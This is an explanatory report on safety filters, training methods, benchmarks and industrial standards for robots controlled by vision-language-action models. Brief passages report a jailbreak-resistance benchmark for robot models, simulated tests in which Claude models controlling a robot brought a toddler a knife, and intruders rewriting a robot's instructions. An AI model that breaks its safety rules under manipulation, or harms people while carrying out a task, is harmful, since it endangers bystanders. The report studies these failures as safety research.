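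Accurate tracking also lets a robot work very close to people without touching them. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that some systems that continuously measure a person's pose can keep an arm moving when the person is only about 20 centimetres away. If the tracking fails, the robot has to stop or make only gentle contact. A relative who walks up behind the robot while it lifts the patient still needs the ordinary protection, because nobody planned for the robot to touch the relative.

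### Between full speed and a stop

Many industrial robots already slow down when a person enters an outer zone and stop when the person enters an inner one, as in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). Slowing down and then stopping also works when a robot is unsure what an object is.

Suppose a needless stop costs 1 unit, and carrying on at full speed near an unrecognised person does 100,000 units of harm on average. A third option is to slow down until any contact would stay within the force limits. Say this costs 0.2 units if nobody is there and does 100 units of harm if somebody is. The average cost of each response is then:

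| Probability of a person | Carry on | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 10.2 | 0.9 |

Slowing down is the best choice when the probability that the object is a person is anywhere between about 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 125. The robot doesn't need a precise estimate, which no classifier can reliably provide, because a guess that is wrong by a factor of 100 will often lead to the same action. Slowing down also disrupts work much less than stopping, so fewer people will be tempted to disable the safeguard.

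While it moves slowly, the robot can collect more evidence by looking from another angle, waiting to see whether the object moves, or asking aloud whether anyone is there. An answer would confirm that the object is a person, but a person might not answer because they are asleep, deaf or too young to understand. If the object still blocks the way, the robot can go around it or ask a human supervisor to check the camera images.

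Slowing down is a poor compromise when the robot can do serious harm at low speed. If it is carrying a knife, slow contact might do 50,000 units of harm on average instead of 100. Slowing down would then be the best choice only if the probability that the object is a person is between about 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 62,500. At any higher probability, the robot should stop. A robot carrying a knife or a pan of hot oil should therefore stop for almost anything it can't identify.

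## Can filters or training make a learned policy keep clear of people?

A robot that stops for everything that might be a person gets little done, so developers have tried two ways to get robots run by vision-language-action models (VLAs) to move around people and keep working. One is to add a safety filter, software that checks each action the policy proposes and changes it as little as needed to meet a safety constraint. The other is to train or instruct the policy itself to keep clear of people. Filters have had better results so far, but most of those results come from tests with cartons and bottles instead of people.

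### How a filter corrects a movement

Most filters for VLAs use a control barrier function. This is a number, h, that the software calculates from the positions of the robot and the things around it. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive constant that the designers choose. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it must not fall at all. If the robot starts in a safe position and always obeys the inequality, h never becomes negative.

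Suppose a gripper slides along a rail towards a person standing still, and h is the gap between them minus a margin of 10 centimetres. If the gripper moves at speed u, h falls at the same rate, so the inequality becomes u ≤ αh. With α at 2 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 1 metre a second when h is 50 centimetres, 0.4 when h is 20 centimetres and 0.1 when h is 5 centimetres.

If the policy asks for a higher speed, the filter looks for the permitted action u closest to the policy's choice. At every control step it solves a small optimisation problem:

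minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

On the rail, the gripper moves at the lower of the two speeds. In open space, the filter changes only the part of the movement that reduces h. If h is 20 centimetres and the policy asks for 0.8 metres a second towards the person and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the person to 0.4 and leaves the sideways speed at 0.3, so the gripper may well pass the person.

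When the person walks towards the gripper at speed v, the limit becomes u ≤ αh − v. If v is 1.6 metres a second and h is 50 centimetres, u can be at most −0.6, so the gripper has to back away at at least 0.6 metres a second. If it is already at the end of its rail, no action satisfies the inequality.

The constant α also determines how hard the robot must be able to brake. A robot moving towards someone standing still, as fast as the limit allows, has to slow down at αu. With α at 10, the value in some of the filters below, a robot moving at 1 metre a second would need to brake at 10 metres per second squared. The robot in the earlier separation example could brake at only about a third of that rate. A filter tuned for slow tabletop movements therefore can't simply be moved to a faster robot.

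### A benchmark without people

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented the first filter of this kind for a VLA. A vision-language model processes the scene once, at the start, and identifies the one obstacle most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. An object detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras measure its position. The software then fits one ellipsoid around the carton and another around the gripper, and h measures the gap between them. The optimisation takes less than half a millisecond.

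To test the filter, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of 16 simulated tabletop tasks with an obstacle added next to the target or in the arm's path. In 1,600 runs, the VLA π0.5 avoided collisions 17% of the time without the filter and 69% with it. The filter also raised task completion from 58% to 68%, partly because the arm no longer knocked over things that then hid the target.

The obstacles in SafeLIBERO are everyday objects. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other benchmarks and marks it as having no close interaction between people and robots. In the original version the obstacles don't move, and any contact that shifts one by more than a millimetre counts as a collision, whether the arm nudges it or strikes it hard. A good score therefore shows that a filter can keep a robot off a stationary object, but not that it can keep the robot clear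 of a person, who moves, changes shape and may arrive halfway through the task.

### From one carton to the whole scene

The best avoidance rate on the benchmark comes from Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*. Their filter doesn't have to pick out the most dangerous obstacle. It builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space and calculates h for every point of the free space by solving Poisson's equation,

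∇²h = f, with h = 0 on every surface,

where f is negative. The same equation gives the steady temperature in a room that is heated evenly throughout while all its surfaces stay at zero degrees. The air is warmest far from any surface and cools smoothly towards each one. Between two walls a metre apart, for instance, with f at −1, the solution is h = x(1 − x)/2, which is 0.125 in the middle and 0.045 at 10 centimetres from a wall. The method works for obstacles of any shape, so nobody has to decide what they are.

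The filter then applies the inequality to hundreds of points on the arm and on any object the gripper is holding. This raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% for π0.5 alone to 91.2%. The VLSA filter reached 73.0% under the same conditions. When Wilkinson and colleagues left out the points on the held object, their filter reached only 76.7%, losing most of its advantage over VLSA.

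With VLPSA, the robot completed the task without a collision in 52% of runs, about the same as the 54% with VLSA. The arm hit things less often but got stuck more often, for example when it tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Near people this is a good trade-off, because an unfinished task rarely hurts anyone, but an operator who counts only finished tasks would have no reason to accept this trade-off.

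Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the filter on a real Franka arm. They had trained the policy on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none with obstacles. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras supplied the map, and the filter checked the arm's movement 150 times a second, so it could correct the arm in the middle of an action chunk. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way while the arm moved the banana twice, and h stayed positive throughout. This is the most encouraging result for people so far, but it is still a demonstration. Two tasks are too few to estimate a failure rate, since a system that failed at one task in ten would get through both 81% of the time.

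### Obstacles that move

A vision-language model is too slow to run at every control step, so VLSA keeps using the obstacle position it measured at the start. Park and colleagues found a faster way to separate targets from obstacles. Their method uses one of π0.5's attention heads, which are small components of the network that determine how much weight to give each part of an image. This head reliably gives the most weight to the object the arm is about to reach for. Their filter, KNOWS, takes that object as the target and treats every other object it tracks as an obstacle. If the attention isn't clearly on one object, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle.

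Reading the attention takes less than a millisecond, and the whole filter takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step. Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. The arm hit them in 71% of runs when the filter used only the obstacles' starting positions, and in 27% with KNOWS.

As built, KNOWS would probably not protect someone who walked up to the robot. Its tracker learned to outline objects that a robot can handle, and it fits a shape to each of them at the start of a run. The filter has no shape for a person who arrives later, so it can't avoid them. Training the tracker on people and letting it add new arrivals would fix this. A person holding the target would be harder to protect, because the filter is designed to let the gripper approach whatever the policy is reaching for.

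*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended the VLSA approach to the wrist and forearm and updated the obstacle's position several times a second. Across six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, collisions fell from 66% of runs to 27%. In tests on a small real arm, an experimenter carried a bottle or box across the arm's path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

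The simulated obstacles moved at 5 centimetres a second, about a thirtieth of walking speed. In a separate test, Agarwal found that the filter lost almost three-quarters of its benefit when the obstacle had moved 5 centimetres from its recorded position, a distance a person walks in a thirtieth of a second. The tracking also assumes that the obstacle stays at the same height, turns little and keeps the same shape, but someone reaching across a table changes height, turns and changes shape.

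### What the guarantees assume

The proof that h stays positive is sound, but h is computed from the scene that the perception system reports. If the system places a person 15 centimetres too far away, a 10-centimetre margin won't prevent contact. If it misses the person, the filter has no inequality for them and passes the policy's action through unchanged.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle, provided that the software has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions. One cause of these failures is that the software discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre, to remove stray readings. This may trim a corner off a carton, and if the obstacle were a person, the points farthest from the centre would include the hands.

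The guarantee in *VLPSA* likewise doesn't cover obstacles that no sensor has observed. This helps explain why the arm still hit something in almost 9% of the simulated runs, even though the simulated sensors had no noise. FreeMove, the factory system, had a safer default because it treated hidden space as occupied.

A filter based on occupied space also has to ignore some of what it measures, or the robot could never pick anything up. In the banana trials, an object detector drew boxes around the banana and the bowl, and the software cleared those boxes from the map. If someone's fingers were on the banana, the box could easily include them. The software also discards measurements within a few centimetres of the arm, because they usually come from the arm itself, so a hand resting on the arm could disappear from the map.

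Mistakes in choosing the obstacle can be hard to detect from the overall collision rate. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model in Agarwal's system misnamed the obstacle and the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was the same as when the system received the correct names.

### When no safe action exists

If someone walks quickly towards an arm with a wall behind it, the filter may have no permitted action left. KNOWS then makes an emergency stop, while Agarwal's filter records the problem and carries out the policy's original action. That is tolerable in an experiment with bottles, but it would be indefensible near people because it would remove the protection when the person is closest.

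A correction can also make the policy behave erratically. Hu and colleagues observed this when an evasive movement left the arm higher than in almost any training example. The filter still checks the erratic movements, so the main consequence is an unfinished task, but people nearby will find the robot harder to predict. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes a possible remedy, which is to apply the barrier while the network is generating the action chunk, so that the chunk accounts for the obstacle from the start. On SafeLIBERO this method avoided collisions in 83% of runs and completed 82% of the tasks, compared with 56% completed by VLPSA, though the tests may have used different scoring rules.

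All of these filters are research software. To count as a safety function, a filter would have to run on separate safety hardware, and so would the perception system that feeds it.

### Training a policy to avoid collisions

In safety-constrained reinforcement learning, the policy tries out actions and receives a reward R for completing the task and a cost C for doing something dangerous. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward whose average cost stays below a limit d. In practice, developers often train it to maximise

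R − λ(C − d)

and raise the penalty λ whenever the average cost exceeds the limit. SafeVLA applied this kind of training to VLAs in 2025. It adds nothing to the robot's reaction time, because the caution is in the network's own parameters.

Hu and colleagues object that such training is expensive and makes safety a "soft objective". The second objection matters more, because the limit d applies to an average. If d allows one collision in 100 runs, a policy that avoids every adult and hits every child can satisfy it if children appear in only 1% of the runs. The average also covers only the situations used in training, and most of those have to be simulated because a robot can't learn by hitting real people.

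Another option is to train the policy on collision-free demonstrations, which Cui and colleagues generated in simulation. For each task, a person specifies a few key positions, which takes under two minutes, and planning software computes many collision-free paths between them. People then screened the results, leaving 19,664 demonstrations across 40 tasks. Some tasks require the arm to steer around a human hand holding an object, and the benchmark includes 462 hand-object combinations.

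The benchmark also tests policies on unfamiliar objects held in hand poses missing from the training data. A home robot will meet such hands every day, so this is a sensible test. Cui and colleagues tested eight VLAs and found that more varied training led to safer movements, but the policies still often failed to complete tasks. This fits earlier results from Song and colleagues, whose policies hit people less often after training with people present, and from Zhou and colleagues, whose policies still hit people in at least 10% of episodes.

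Developers can also train the filter. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) does this for robots that travel through public places. In simulation, a conventional barrier function receives exact information about the surroundings, and a neural network learns to make similar corrections from ordinary camera images. In each trial, the robot has 50 seconds to reach a goal without hitting a moving person or anything else. The tests use reconstructions of a lobby, a library and an outdoor area, with 100 trials for each combination of policy, filter and scene.

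Learning from images makes the filter cheaper, since the robot needs no depth sensor, and the test at least includes a person. But unlike a filter that uses depth sensors, one that has learned from images can fail to detect someone in an unusual pose for the same reasons the policy can.

### Rules in plain language

Google DeepMind has tried to give robots rules in ordinary language. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) calls a set of such rules a constitution, and uses a benchmark named ASIMOV to test how well models judge dangerous situations. Automatically amending one constitution raised its agreement with human judgement from 68.7% to 80.6%. Google also trained the reasoning models that accompany its VLAs on questions from ASIMOV, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025).

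The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). It uses scenarios from real injury reports and adds generated videos. *VLESA* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the video test, which has 287 clips of 5 to 10 seconds. In each clip a safe situation turns dangerous, and the model has to raise the alarm at the right moment. GPT-5 (2025) did so in about 8% of cases and the best model tested in about 56%. The specialised system in *VLESA* reached 81%, but only when alarms up to one second early or late counted as correct, and a person can walk 1.5 metres in one second. Every clip contains a danger, so the test doesn't penalise false alarms in situations that stay safe.

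On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether people can trick a robot's model into breaking its rules. The company reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a person would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts. The benchmark accompanied Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada describes as the company's most capable VLA, with improved safety (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

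A high score on written safety questions is weak evidence that a model will control a robot safely, because the model may not recognise when a safety rule applies. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first with written questions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always chose the safe action in writing, but they often misinterpreted their surroundings when controlling the robot, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so failures should be less common in ordinary use.

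Rules are useful for commands that are dangerous in themselves, such as an instruction to put bleach in a drink, which a distance sensor would not detect. Rules do little to protect a person behind a robot that is carrying out a harmless command. Google's approach therefore has several layers, and the model can trigger a separate collision-avoidance system when needed. That system should also run when the model hasn't triggered it, because a model that fails to detect a person may not trigger it.

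### Softening the arm when a person appears

Mahmoud and colleagues' SafeHumanoid system uses a vision-language model to adjust how a Unitree G1 humanoid moves. The robot sends one or two camera images a second to a server, where the model fills in a fixed form about the scene, including the task, how fragile the object is and whether a person is present. The software then finds the most similar of 16 stored scenarios, seven of which include a visible hand, and sends that scenario's speed and joint settings to the robot.

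The most important setting is each joint's stiffness, which determines how hard the motor controller pulls the joint towards its target. The stored values range from 10 to 60, so a blocked joint pushes a sixth as hard at the lowest setting as at the highest. The system also increases damping and lowers speed near people. If two scenarios match about equally well, or none matches well enough, it switches to a cautious default.

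In six tabletop tasks, the robot became softer and slower when an experimenter put a hand in the workspace, and returned to normal afterwards. It did so even when handing over a pin, which was in none of the stored scenarios. But a trial counted as a success if the settings changed in the right direction, so the results don't show how hard the robot would have hit anyone. The robot also followed predefined poses instead of a VLA's commands.

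SafeHumanoid can take up to 1.4 seconds to adjust the arm's stiffness, and the wait for the next image could add up to another second. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second could cover 3.6 metres before the arm softened. SafeHumanoid could make a planned handover gentler, but it can't protect somebody who reaches in suddenly. It would be safer to keep the arm soft by default and stiffen it only while the system has recent evidence that nobody is near.

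### Cameras around the room

A filter on the robot can't react to someone hidden behind the carton the robot is carrying, but a ceiling camera can often detect that person. NVIDIA's Outside-In blueprint uses external cameras to watch the whole space, and FORT Robotics plans to supply similar systems for Agility's Digit. External cameras work whichever way the robot is facing, and several robots can share them.

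Covering the people in a building takes more cameras than covering its floor. A camera 3 metres up with a 90-degree view covers a strip of floor 6 metres wide, but at a height of 1.7 metres, roughly head height for a standing adult, the strip is only 2.6 metres wide. A 30-metre aisle needs five cameras to cover the floor and 12 to cover everyone's head. Even then, people can be hidden under tables, between shelves or behind the robot.

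The system also has to combine the cameras' measurements with the robot's own position. If the robot misjudges its heading by 2 degrees, a person 5 metres away will appear 17 centimetres from their true position. Network delays add to the reaction time, so the robot has to keep farther away from people. If the connection fails, the robot has to stop or slow down by itself, because a lack of camera data doesn't mean the aisle is empty.

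### Which failures each method catches

A policy can fail to avoid someone who is in plain view, someone its cameras can't see, or someone who is visible but whom no network recognises as a person. The methods differ in how much they help in these cases:

| Method | Policy ignores a person in plain view | Person hidden from the robot's cameras | Person visible but not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
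| Filter that avoids identified objects (VLSA, KNOWS) | Helps if the person is on its list of obstacles | No help | No help |
| Filter that avoids all occupied space (VLPSA) | Helps | Helps only if another sensor covers the spot | Helps |
| Safety training | Makes this less common | No help | Little help |
| Rules in plain language | Too slow for sudden movements | No help | No help |
| SafeHumanoid | Softens contact after a delay | No help | Helps only if the cautious default applies |
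| External depth cameras that stop the robot for any object | Helps | Helps if the person is in their view | Helps |

A filter helps less if it fails in the same situations as the policy. Suppose the policy would hit a person in 10% of encounters and the filter misses the person in 1%. If these failures are unrelated, the robot hits someone in 1 in 1,000 encounters. But if the filter misses people because they are hidden from a camera that the policy also uses, the policy probably won't avoid them either, and the rate could be as high as 1 in 100.

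In these experiments, the policy and the filter often share cameras. On Agarwal's real arm, both used the same external camera, so a box in front of it would have left the filter with no view and the policy with only its wrist camera. The two would be less likely to fail together if the filter had its own sensors, or if it reacted to occupied space without having to recognise people. To measure the remaining risk of joint failure, testers would have to record how often the filter fails in runs where the policy alone would have hit somebody, using realistic dummies instead of milk cartons.

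## Do industrial robot standards fit a general-purpose learned controller?

An employer using a robot run by a vision-language-action model (VLA) needs good grounds for believing that the whole installation is safe, even though a filter or a more careful policy can make the robot less likely to hit someone. For industrial arms, those grounds usually come from following ISO 10218. Part 1 of the standard is for the company that makes the robot, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the company that sets it up for a particular job.

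### From the robot maker to the shop floor

The scope of Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) describes the robot as an incomplete machine. An arm on its own has no gripper, task or surroundings, so nobody can yet judge whether it is safe to stand beside. The maker builds in the stops and monitored limits that an integrator will need and explains how to use them.

Suppose a cosmetics company wants an arm to lift bottles off a conveyor and pack them in cartons. Under Part 2, the integrator describes the task, the bottles, the gripper, the layout and the people who will come near the arm, including the cleaner and whoever clears jams. The integrator then lists the hazards, adds guards or limits, and tests the finished installation. The result is valid only for this application, so if the company later wants the same arm to cut the cartons open, someone has to assess the blade and the new movements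 first.

Usually no government inspector approves the robot before it starts work. The American version of the standard, R15.06, adopts both parts and adds a third for the companies that use the robots, according to The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025). The industry association A3 publishes R15.06, and its director of robot standards notes that the law often doesn't require companies to follow such standards (Franklin, in *The Latest in Robot Safety Standards*). OSHA has no rule specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and on every employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. A published standard can help an inspector prove that the industry recognised the hazard.

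EU law gives the standard a more formal role. Makers must meet the safety requirements of the Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces in January 2027. They can do this by following a standard, but they don't have to. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard under the directive, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards body CEN approved the 2025 edition of Part 1 in January 2025, but approval alone doesn't create this presumption. Employers must separately choose suitable equipment and assess the risks to their staff.

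### What changed in 2025

The 2025 edition incorporated ISO/TS 15066, which contained the separation formula and the contact limits. It also applies the word "collaborative" to the application instead of the robot. The same light arm may be suitable for handing someone a towel but not a saw, so a seller can't show that a particular use is suitable by calling the arm a collaborative robot. This is sensible but awkward for a VLA, because the label now depends on the task, and the robot's main attraction is that its tasks aren't fixed in advance.

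The new edition of ISO 10218 divides robots into Class I, for small, weak and slow robots, and Class II, for all others. Safety functions on Class II robots have to meet stricter requirements. A robot strong enough to unload a lorry would be in Class II. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision also makes explicit many safety-function requirements that the 2011 edition only implied.

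Hartmann and colleagues count 81 defined terms in Part 1, up from 38. One new term, "software limit", matters for learned controllers because engineers can use software to keep an arm out of a region without building a wall. They also list a new requirement to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which might mean reaching around a guard with a programmed arm but could mean telling a VLA-controlled robot to throw a box to a colleague.

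Cybersecurity is another addition, but only where it affects safety. An intruder who changes a VLA's instructions can make the robot move in ways it shouldn't, and the speed limit in the safety controller no longer protects against those movements if the intruder can change it too. If the policy runs on a remote server, the connection gives intruders another way in, so the safety controller should not accept new limits over that connection.

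### Kitchens, shops and moving bases

Part 1 doesn't apply to consumer products, healthcare robots, robots that lift people, or service robots in places open to the public. It can therefore cover an arm on a factory bench but not an identical arm on a kitchen worktop. It probably also excludes Telexistence's VLA-run robots at convenience-store tills, if shoppers can reach them.

Part 1 can cover an arm on a mobile platform, but it also excludes the hazards of mobility, such as the platform driving into someone. The annex that matches the standard to EU law lists mobility hazards as "Not covered".

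This split suits a machine whose base stops before its arm starts to work. Some VLAs control the base and arm at the same time, as in the *π0.5* home trials. The integrator then has to combine an arm standard with a standard for mobile machines and assess how the base and arm move together.

### What an integrator can no longer assume

The scope of ISO 10218 does not exclude learned controllers. The definition of an industrial robot, as quoted in a reader's comment on The Robot Report's article, includes the words "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". But the integrator's assessment relies on facts about the job that are not fixed in advance when a VLA controls the robot.

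The most obvious problem with applying industrial robot standards to a vision-language-action (VLA) model is that the list of tasks to assess can be too long. If a robot can perform 10 actions on 50 kinds of object in 20 places, there are 10,000 combinations. Testing each for five minutes would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, and a single test wouldn't prove much because a VLA may move differently the next time. There may also be nobody to do the assessment. A shift supervisor can change the application just by asking the robot to do a new job, and the integrator may have left the site months earlier.

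A speed limit applies to all 10,000 combinations, and a fence protects people even from tasks that nobody thought of. But these protections don't prevent harm from the result of a task. The robot could place a heavy box half off a high shelf, slowly and gently, and the box could fall on someone an hour later. The robot could also put a carton in front of the scanner that is supposed to stop it. Integrators can mount scanners out of the robot's reach. Preventing badly placed boxes is harder, and the simplest measure may be to keep the robot away from high shelves.

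Loads are easier to deal with, as long as only their weight matters. If a robot's moving parts weigh 30 kilograms and it brakes in 15 centimetres, a 10-kilogram load lengthens the braking distance to about 20 centimetres at the same speed and braking force. Engineers can use the longer distance all the time and have a safety function stop the robot if it picks up anything heavier than 10 kilograms. This requires 5 more centimetres of space, but the calculation no longer depends on which object the robot picks up.

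Part 1 doesn't cover the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. An integrator can easily keep these away from an arm that packs bottles, but a VLA-controlled robot told to clear a warehouse aisle might pick up a leaking car battery. Limiting its speed or force wouldn't stop the acid from dripping on someone. The site has to keep such things out of reach, or the integrator has to fit a gripper that can hold only certain containers.

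An unknown path is probably the least serious problem for a fixed arm, because the integrator can assume the arm might be at any point it can reach. This requires more floor space. With a reach of 0.8 metres and the separation distance of 1.09 metres from the earlier example, people have to stay out of a circle of about 11 square metres if the arm may swing anywhere. If a safety function confines the arm to a quarter circle, the area shrinks to about 7 square metres. The policy can then move the arm along any path inside the quarter circle without the integrator having to predict it.

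The integrator still needs to check clearance inside the arm's permitted space, because an arm on an untested path can pin someone against a post that the programmed path would have avoided. The integrator can move the post, restrict the arm further or keep people out. On a mobile robot, the permitted space moves with the base, so the integrator would have to check every post in the building.

Software updates cause a different problem. When an engineer edits a conventional program to move one bottle to a new position, the rest of the program normally stays the same. But retraining a VLA adjusts parameters that all its tasks share, so training a robot to fold cartons better could also change how it passes a person. If the developer released a new version every month, at least four newer versions would appear before the 21 weeks of testing for one version ended. Even without an update, a new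 prompt can make the same network behave in a new way.

A separate safety controller avoids much of the retesting after policy updates if its own software and limits stay fixed. The integrator can validate the controller once, and an update to the policy then can't raise the robot's top speed or enlarge its permitted space. The site would still need to repeat tests after each update for the hazards that the limits don't cover. If the safety function includes a learned person detector, an update to the detector changes the protection itself, and the earlier validation may no longer be valid.

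The last assumption is that only working adults have access to the robot. Part 1 leaves out hazards that arise when the public, people of all ages or non-working adults have access. Warehouses mostly satisfy this assumption, though visiting lorry drivers and temporary staff may know little about the robot. A VLA weakens it because anyone who can speak can give the robot a command, whereas programming an ordinary arm takes a handheld control and some knowledge of how to use it. An employer can restore part of that barrier by having the robot accept instructions only from trained staff who have logged in. A fence protects untrained visitors as well as it protects experts, but contact limits based on healthy adults protect children less well.

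### Standards for robots that move around

For the hazards of mobility, integrators have to turn to other documents. Two of the four main ones are still drafts:

| Document | Latest known stage | Machines covered | Robots that must balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Published | Driverless industrial trucks, such as automated forklifts | Excluded |
| R15.08 series (US) | Part 1 in 2020, Part 2 in 2023, Part 3 in 2026 | Industrial mobile robots, with or without arms | Not excluded, but no tests of active balance |
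| ISO 26058-1 | Working draft, June 2026 | Industrial mobile robots other than trucks | Excluded |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, June 2026 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance | Covered |

The R15.08 series comes closest to covering a VLA-run robot with wheels and arms. Part 1 is for the maker, Part 2 for the integrator and Part 3 for the user. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the maker has to document a "specified operating environment" in which the robot's risks are acceptable. This is useful for a general-purpose robot because it describes a kind of place instead of a single task. But the standard is meant mainly for structured or semi-structured sites where people have had training. A3 reaffirmed Part 1 in 2026 without technical changes, so its text is older than the term "VLA".

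A company that sells in both America and Europe can't assume that a robot meeting one region's mobile-robot standard also meets the other's. R15.06 is the American adoption of ISO 10218, but R15.08 is not an adoption of ISO 3691-4, as Franklin explains in Plant Engineering's *Robot safety standard updates, advice*. The ISO draft for industrial mobile robots may eventually narrow this gap. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* describes the draft as the first part of a series, with a second part on integration to follow. The draft leaves driverless trucks to ISO 3691-4 and balancing robots to ISO 25785-1.

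The R15.08 committee has considered adding technical reports, which give guidance without setting requirements. Robotics & Automation News (2023) listed additional stability tests and combining data from several sensors among the likely topics. Technical report R15.108 is part of this work, but its contents don't seem to be public.

### The draft for robots that can fall

Before ISO 25785-1, humanoids had no international safety standard of their own for industrial work. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the British standards body BSI's notice of the proposal, explains that ISO 3691-4 excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address mobility, and ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, doesn't apply in industry.

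By June 2026 the proposal had become a committee draft, which the responsible committee reviews before the wider membership votes on it. Falls are central to the draft because it covers robots that have to balance. The summary in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* doesn't state what a robot must do to prevent a fall or how softly it must land, and it doesn't mention learned control.

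The new standard covers only workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so it would not apply to a humanoid that greets visitors at a theme park. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. On a plain reading, this would exclude a humanoid that a remote operator always steered, but not one steered by its own policy. A planned second part will deal with integration. Until it appears, a maker could meet the new standard while the integrator had no matching standard for the finished application.

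Work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), which would put publication in mid-2028. Agility's Digit 5 is due before then, so its first customers will probably have to judge the robot without the standard. AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026) notes that companies deploying humanoids currently bear the risk of injury and damage from falls. The European standards body also plans to adopt the standard, and a German project for this began in March 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

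Novanta, a robot component supplier that is helping to draft the standard, reports that the drafting group wants to define safety outcomes and let makers decide how to achieve them. One reason is to leave room for rapid changes in AI control. The standard would then not go out of date as soon as a maker switched to a different kind of network. But an outcome such as "the robot shall not fall on people" is useful only if a test can detect when a robot fails to meet it.

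A new international standard tests walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*. A robot that climbs stairs well is less likely to fall on them, but the test doesn't measure what happens to a person below if the robot falls.

China may set standards faster and give them more legal force. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, on subjects from capability tests to safety governance (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). On 2 December it announced a consultation on plans for several mandatory national standards, including some for humanoids' mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). These are plans to write standards, so makers don't yet have requirements to follow.

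### What the IEEE study group found

The IEEE humanoid study group published its report in September 2025 to identify gaps for standards committees to fill. Prather and Keller argue that most robot safety standards rest on an unwritten assumption that the robot has a fixed base or one that stays upright by itself. R15.08 is the only standard they found that doesn't exclude balancing robots, but its stability tests cover only loads that are too heavy or too far from the base.

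The first recommendation in the report on humanoids is that committees classify all robots by what they can do, rather than by whether they are "humanoid", because people disagree about whether a robot needs legs or a head to count as one. An example scale for mobility puts a fixed arm at level 0, a robot on a stable base at level 1, one that has to balance at level 2, one that can also step at level 3, and one that can grip its surroundings to climb at level 4. A separate scale describes how freely people can redirect a robot while it works.

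Classifying robots by how they move and how they are used would help standards cover those run by vision-language-action models. A wheeled robot and a two-legged one could run the same policy but need very different stop functions. Two identical robots could also need different rules if one repeats a fixed task and the other takes spoken requests. Labels such as "humanoid" or "AI robot" don't capture these differences.

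For warehouses, Prather and Keller consider most of the risks manageable and recommend extending ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 instead of writing new standards. They worry more about balance, where each maker must prove on its own that its robot is safe enough. They also warn that when performance depends on a particular combination of task, robot, environment and inputs, the range of situations to validate is "at the limits of practicability". Their warning is about balance, but it applies at least as well to a policy that accepts open-ended instructions.

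Performance levels alone are not enough for balance functions, because a humanoid can fall even when every part is working. The car industry has a separate standard for this kind of failure, ISO 21448, under which engineers look for situations where a system works as intended but still causes harm. Prather and Keller recommend a similar analysis for humanoids, alongside the usual failure rates.

### Do learned controllers need new requirements?

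The case for keeping the existing standards is that they already require engineers not to depend on the ordinary controller, whether it is a program or a neural network. Adding rules about networks could distract engineers from the limits that protect people, and the rules would soon be out of date. This argument is convincing for a fixed arm behind a fence, because the integrator can assess the worst movement the machine can make and leave the policy unrestricted inside the fence.

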